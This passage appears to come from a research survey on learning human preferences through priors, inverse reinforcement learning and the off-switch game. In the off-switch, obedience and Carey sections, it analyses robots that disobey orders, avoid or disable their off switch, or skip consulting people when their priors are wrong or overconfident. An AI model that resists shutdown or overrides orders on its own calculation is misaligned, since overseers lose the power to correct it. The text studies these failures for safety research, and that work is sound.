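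| Learned prior | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Learned prior, no demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

The learned prior helped most when the agent had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. Ordinary training on the same earlier tasks gave worse results than no earlier training, so experience with other tasks doesn't guarantee a useful prior. In a simpler game, a network that started from random values matched the learned prior when given 20 or more demonstrations.

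*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that needs only one demonstration of a new task and doesn't need anyone to label which earlier demonstrations belong together. Both methods assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Xu and colleagues tested unfamiliar objects and houses, but the kinds of goal stayed the same.

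An assistant can badly misjudge a person who differs from the training population. Suppose it has learned from a thousand commuters that the penalty people assign to getting wet averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new commuter minds much more, and the estimate from her behaviour alone is 9, with a standard error of 0.7. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 6.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the assistant is nearly certain that her penalty is below 7.5. If the thousand commuters had varied more, with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate would have been 8.6.

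The assistant could notice that something is wrong, because under the narrow prior the probability that behaviour would suggest a value this far from 5 is only about three in a million. It could then widen the prior, though this would make it somewhat less accurate about ordinary commuters. It gets no such warning if she differs from other people in a way that her behaviour doesn't reveal, such as having R₃ when most commuters in the training data have R₁.

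### Priors from language models

Collecting demonstrations from a thousand people is expensive, so researchers have begun to take priors from language models instead. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, do this in a form that keeps the prior visible. They write the reward as a sum,

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a)

where r⁰ is an initial guess and r′ is a correction learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. For one version of r⁰, they give the language model GPT-5 a description of the task and ask it for a reward function as computer code. They generate five candidates, keep the one that runs best and then leave it unchanged. They derive the method as MAP estimation with a Gaussian prior, so large corrections need strong evidence.

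The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks with direct access to object positions, and two in which the robot saw only images. A scripted teacher supplied comparisons in batches of 50, based on the true reward. Of the priors tested, the language model's reward function led to the highest success rate and the fastest learning on the four manipulation tasks with known positions, such as opening a door. On walking tasks, it led to slower learning than a simple hand-written rule about keeping the torso upright. The researchers conclude that language models have difficulty writing rewards for the dynamics of movement.

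Keeping the initial guess and learning a correction to it also worked better than retraining it on new data. On a button-pressing task, a reward function learned from demonstrations and then retrained on comparisons got stuck at 20 per cent success, while the same function with a separate correction reached 100 per cent.

The range allowed for r′ limits how far comparisons can overrule the prior. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues rescale r⁰ to have a standard deviation of 1 and, in practice, confine r′ to between −1 and 1. If r⁰ separates two situations by more than two standard deviations, no amount of evidence can reverse their order. They report that learning was robust even to priors with their meaning reversed, so this limit apparently did little harm in their tasks. But for an agent that serves people with unusual wishes, the limit would amount to giving some of those wishes a prior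 probability of zero.

Other systems use language models in less visible ways. *Masked IRL* (2025) asks a language model which parts of a situation are irrelevant to a spoken instruction, then penalises reward functions that respond to those parts. If the person does care about one of them, the penalty steers the learner away from the correct reward function. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose and revise reward functions, written as code, until they explain an expert's behaviour. People can read and check the code, but the prior consists of whatever programs the model tends to write. The prior is least visible in *MindZero* (2026), which trains a model to output hypotheses about a person's goals, with their posterior probabilities, without carrying out Bayes' rule. This saves a great deal of computation but leaves no separate prior for a designer to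 change when testing alternatives.

Evidence on how much a language model's choice of prior matters comes mainly from ordinary statistics. *LLM-BI* (2025) compared priors from a language model with hand-written ones in a regression with 100 data points, and the posteriors were nearly identical. Asking the model again could produce different priors. This variation is harmless with this much data on quantities that the data determine, but it would matter for an agent choosing between R₁ and R₃, because their odds might change from one query to the next. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) suggests asking for at least two sets of priors and a critique of each, which a designer could use in a sensitivity analysis.

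### When asking seems pointless

The person can often tell the agent what it cannot learn from her behaviour or its prior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show in *The Off-Switch Game* that whether an agent has a reason to consult her depends on its prior. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

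A person who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot would act if the mean of U were positive and otherwise switch itself off. Its gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign, but it can be tiny. The next table shows the gain when the robot's belief about U is normal with a mean of 1. In the last column, the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 instead of perfect, and would wrongly stop 27 per cent of actions worth 1 point.

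| Standard deviation of the belief | Gain, person never errs | Gain, person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.083 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.26 |

If an interruption loses a robot 0.01 points, only the robots in the top two rows should consult even a perfect adviser. If the adviser sometimes errs, only the most uncertain robot should wait. The others expect to do better by acting without her or disabling the switch.

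The robot calculates all these gains from its own belief. If the action would actually leave the person 10 points worse off, waiting for a perfect adviser would prevent that loss, but a robot with a standard deviation of 0.25 still calculates a gain of two millionths of a point. An overconfident prior therefore leaves the robot with almost no reason to seek the information that would correct it.

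In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, so making it as uncertain as possible is not a solution. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the second effect grew with the number of actions available. The researchers also point out that the person is the only source of information in their off-switch game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it can elsewhere, and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

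### Orders as evidence

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order from a person in each of many rounds. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate, even if it isn't the one ordered. If its prior and its model of the person are right, a robot that acts on the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. It gains by ignoring mistaken orders, and if the person makes no mistakes, it always obeys.

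A wrong model can reverse this. In the simulations, the person's wishes depended on features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, which is another case where a small prior weight is safer than a weight of zero.

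They also compared the posterior mean with the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the reward that makes the orders most probable and equals the MAP estimate under a uniform prior. With a suitable limit on the size of the rewards, a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate follows any first order that some reward function could justify. A robot that uses the posterior mean may not, because a prior that makes the order look bad enough can outweigh it. A wrong value of β only rescales the maximum-likelihood estimate, so it doesn't change what the robot does. For the posterior mean, β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior, so a robot that thinks people give orders almost at random will mostly follow its prior.

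To detect missing features, the robot can obey the first ten orders and check how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first. Unless it would have followed nearly all of them, it keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that such a check detects only some errors. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game.) A robot could pass the check despite a programming mistake that makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. If it always carries out the bad one, it will predict the orders perfectly and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

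### Can an off switch survive a wrong prior?

Carey's main example concerns the switch itself. A safe action is worth 1 point and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever the person tells it about θ. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50 points, which makes her average score negative no matter what she orders.

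An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 points from carrying on and none from stopping. If the designers force it to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average of 0.9 points. But the robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Giving the robot the same number of points for shutting down as it would have earned by continuing also fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit.

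Carey adds that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior could cause the same problem. This is true, but the prior has to be extreme. Suppose a robot has the correct reward formula, but its designers gave θ = 1 too low a probability. The robot prefers the risky action if that probability is below 1 in 52. If it assumes the human gives a wrong order half a per cent of the time, a single order to play safe multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199. The robot will therefore ignore the order only if it started with odds of less than about 1 in 10,000. If she then orders a shutdown and the robot treats her errors as independent, it will ignore both orders only if it started with odds of less than about one in a million. With a sign error in the reward formula, or a prior of exactly zero on θ = 1, the robot will ignore any number of orders.

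The defenders' theorems assume that the robot has the correct posterior, so they do not cover these cases. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work even if some part of the robot is wrong, and recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest. The robot must also have no incentive to remove this module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

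Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead change how the robot interprets the person. In their example, two blocks of a four-block shape are already in place, the person adds the third, and the robot adds the last. The shape she wants needs both new blocks at the side, while the other possible shape needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

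An ordinary IRL robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. If she puts her block at the side, that was her only sensible move for the shape she wants, but one of two equally good moves for the other. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2. If the robot's prior for her shape is b, its posterior is at most

2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. In that case the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the wrong shape. So if the robot starts out more than two thirds confident in the wrong goal, no move she can make will correct it.

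The robot could instead assume that she chose her move with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the other shape would have done better to put her block on top, since that would have removed all doubt. A block at the side therefore signals the shape she wants. If she is perfectly rational, the robot's posterior for that shape rises to 1 from any prior above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in one step if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't leave the person worse off.

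The robot now depends less on its reward prior but more on its model of how the person behaves. If she puts her block at the side while building, without thinking about the robot, the robot will draw a confident conclusion from an accident. Earlier work raised this objection to robots that read actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot is at least more responsive to the person, whether or not its model is accurate. This responsiveness is an advantage if she can learn the convention.

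### Which questions to ask

When questions are limited, the agent should ask where an answer would matter most. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) applies the value-at-risk bound to each situation separately. The robot asks what to do in the situation with the highest bound, updates its posterior and repeats this until every bound is below a chosen limit. In one of the paper's grids, the risk-aware robot asked about a danger it could avoid, while a method that asked where the expert's action was most uncertain used its second question near a kind of cell that the robot couldn't avoid.

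They also tested a version in which a person marks the good and bad parts of a path that the robot proposes. An older method, which chooses the path expected to be most informative, learned more from each path but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that combines what people say with what they do. It asks a question only if the expected gain in information outweighs the disruption. In cooking tasks, it made significantly fewer mistakes than the baseline methods.

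Both robots use their current beliefs to decide what to ask, so a confidently wrong prior can lead them to ask the wrong questions or none at all. One remedy is to give the robot a set of priors and have it ask a question whenever any of them makes the question worthwhile. For the earlier robot, whose belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the gain from consulting a perfect adviser is two millionths of a point. If its designers move 1 per cent of that belief to the possibility that the action loses 50 points, the gain rises to half a point.

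The drawback is that this robot asks many questions. If an interruption loses a tenth of a point, the robot will ask about any action that somebody on the design team can imagine losing more than 10 points, and people who tire of answering may stop reading the questions. The designers can limit the interruptions by lowering the 1 per cent or by excluding the more far-fetched losses, but then they have to decide which losses to exclude.
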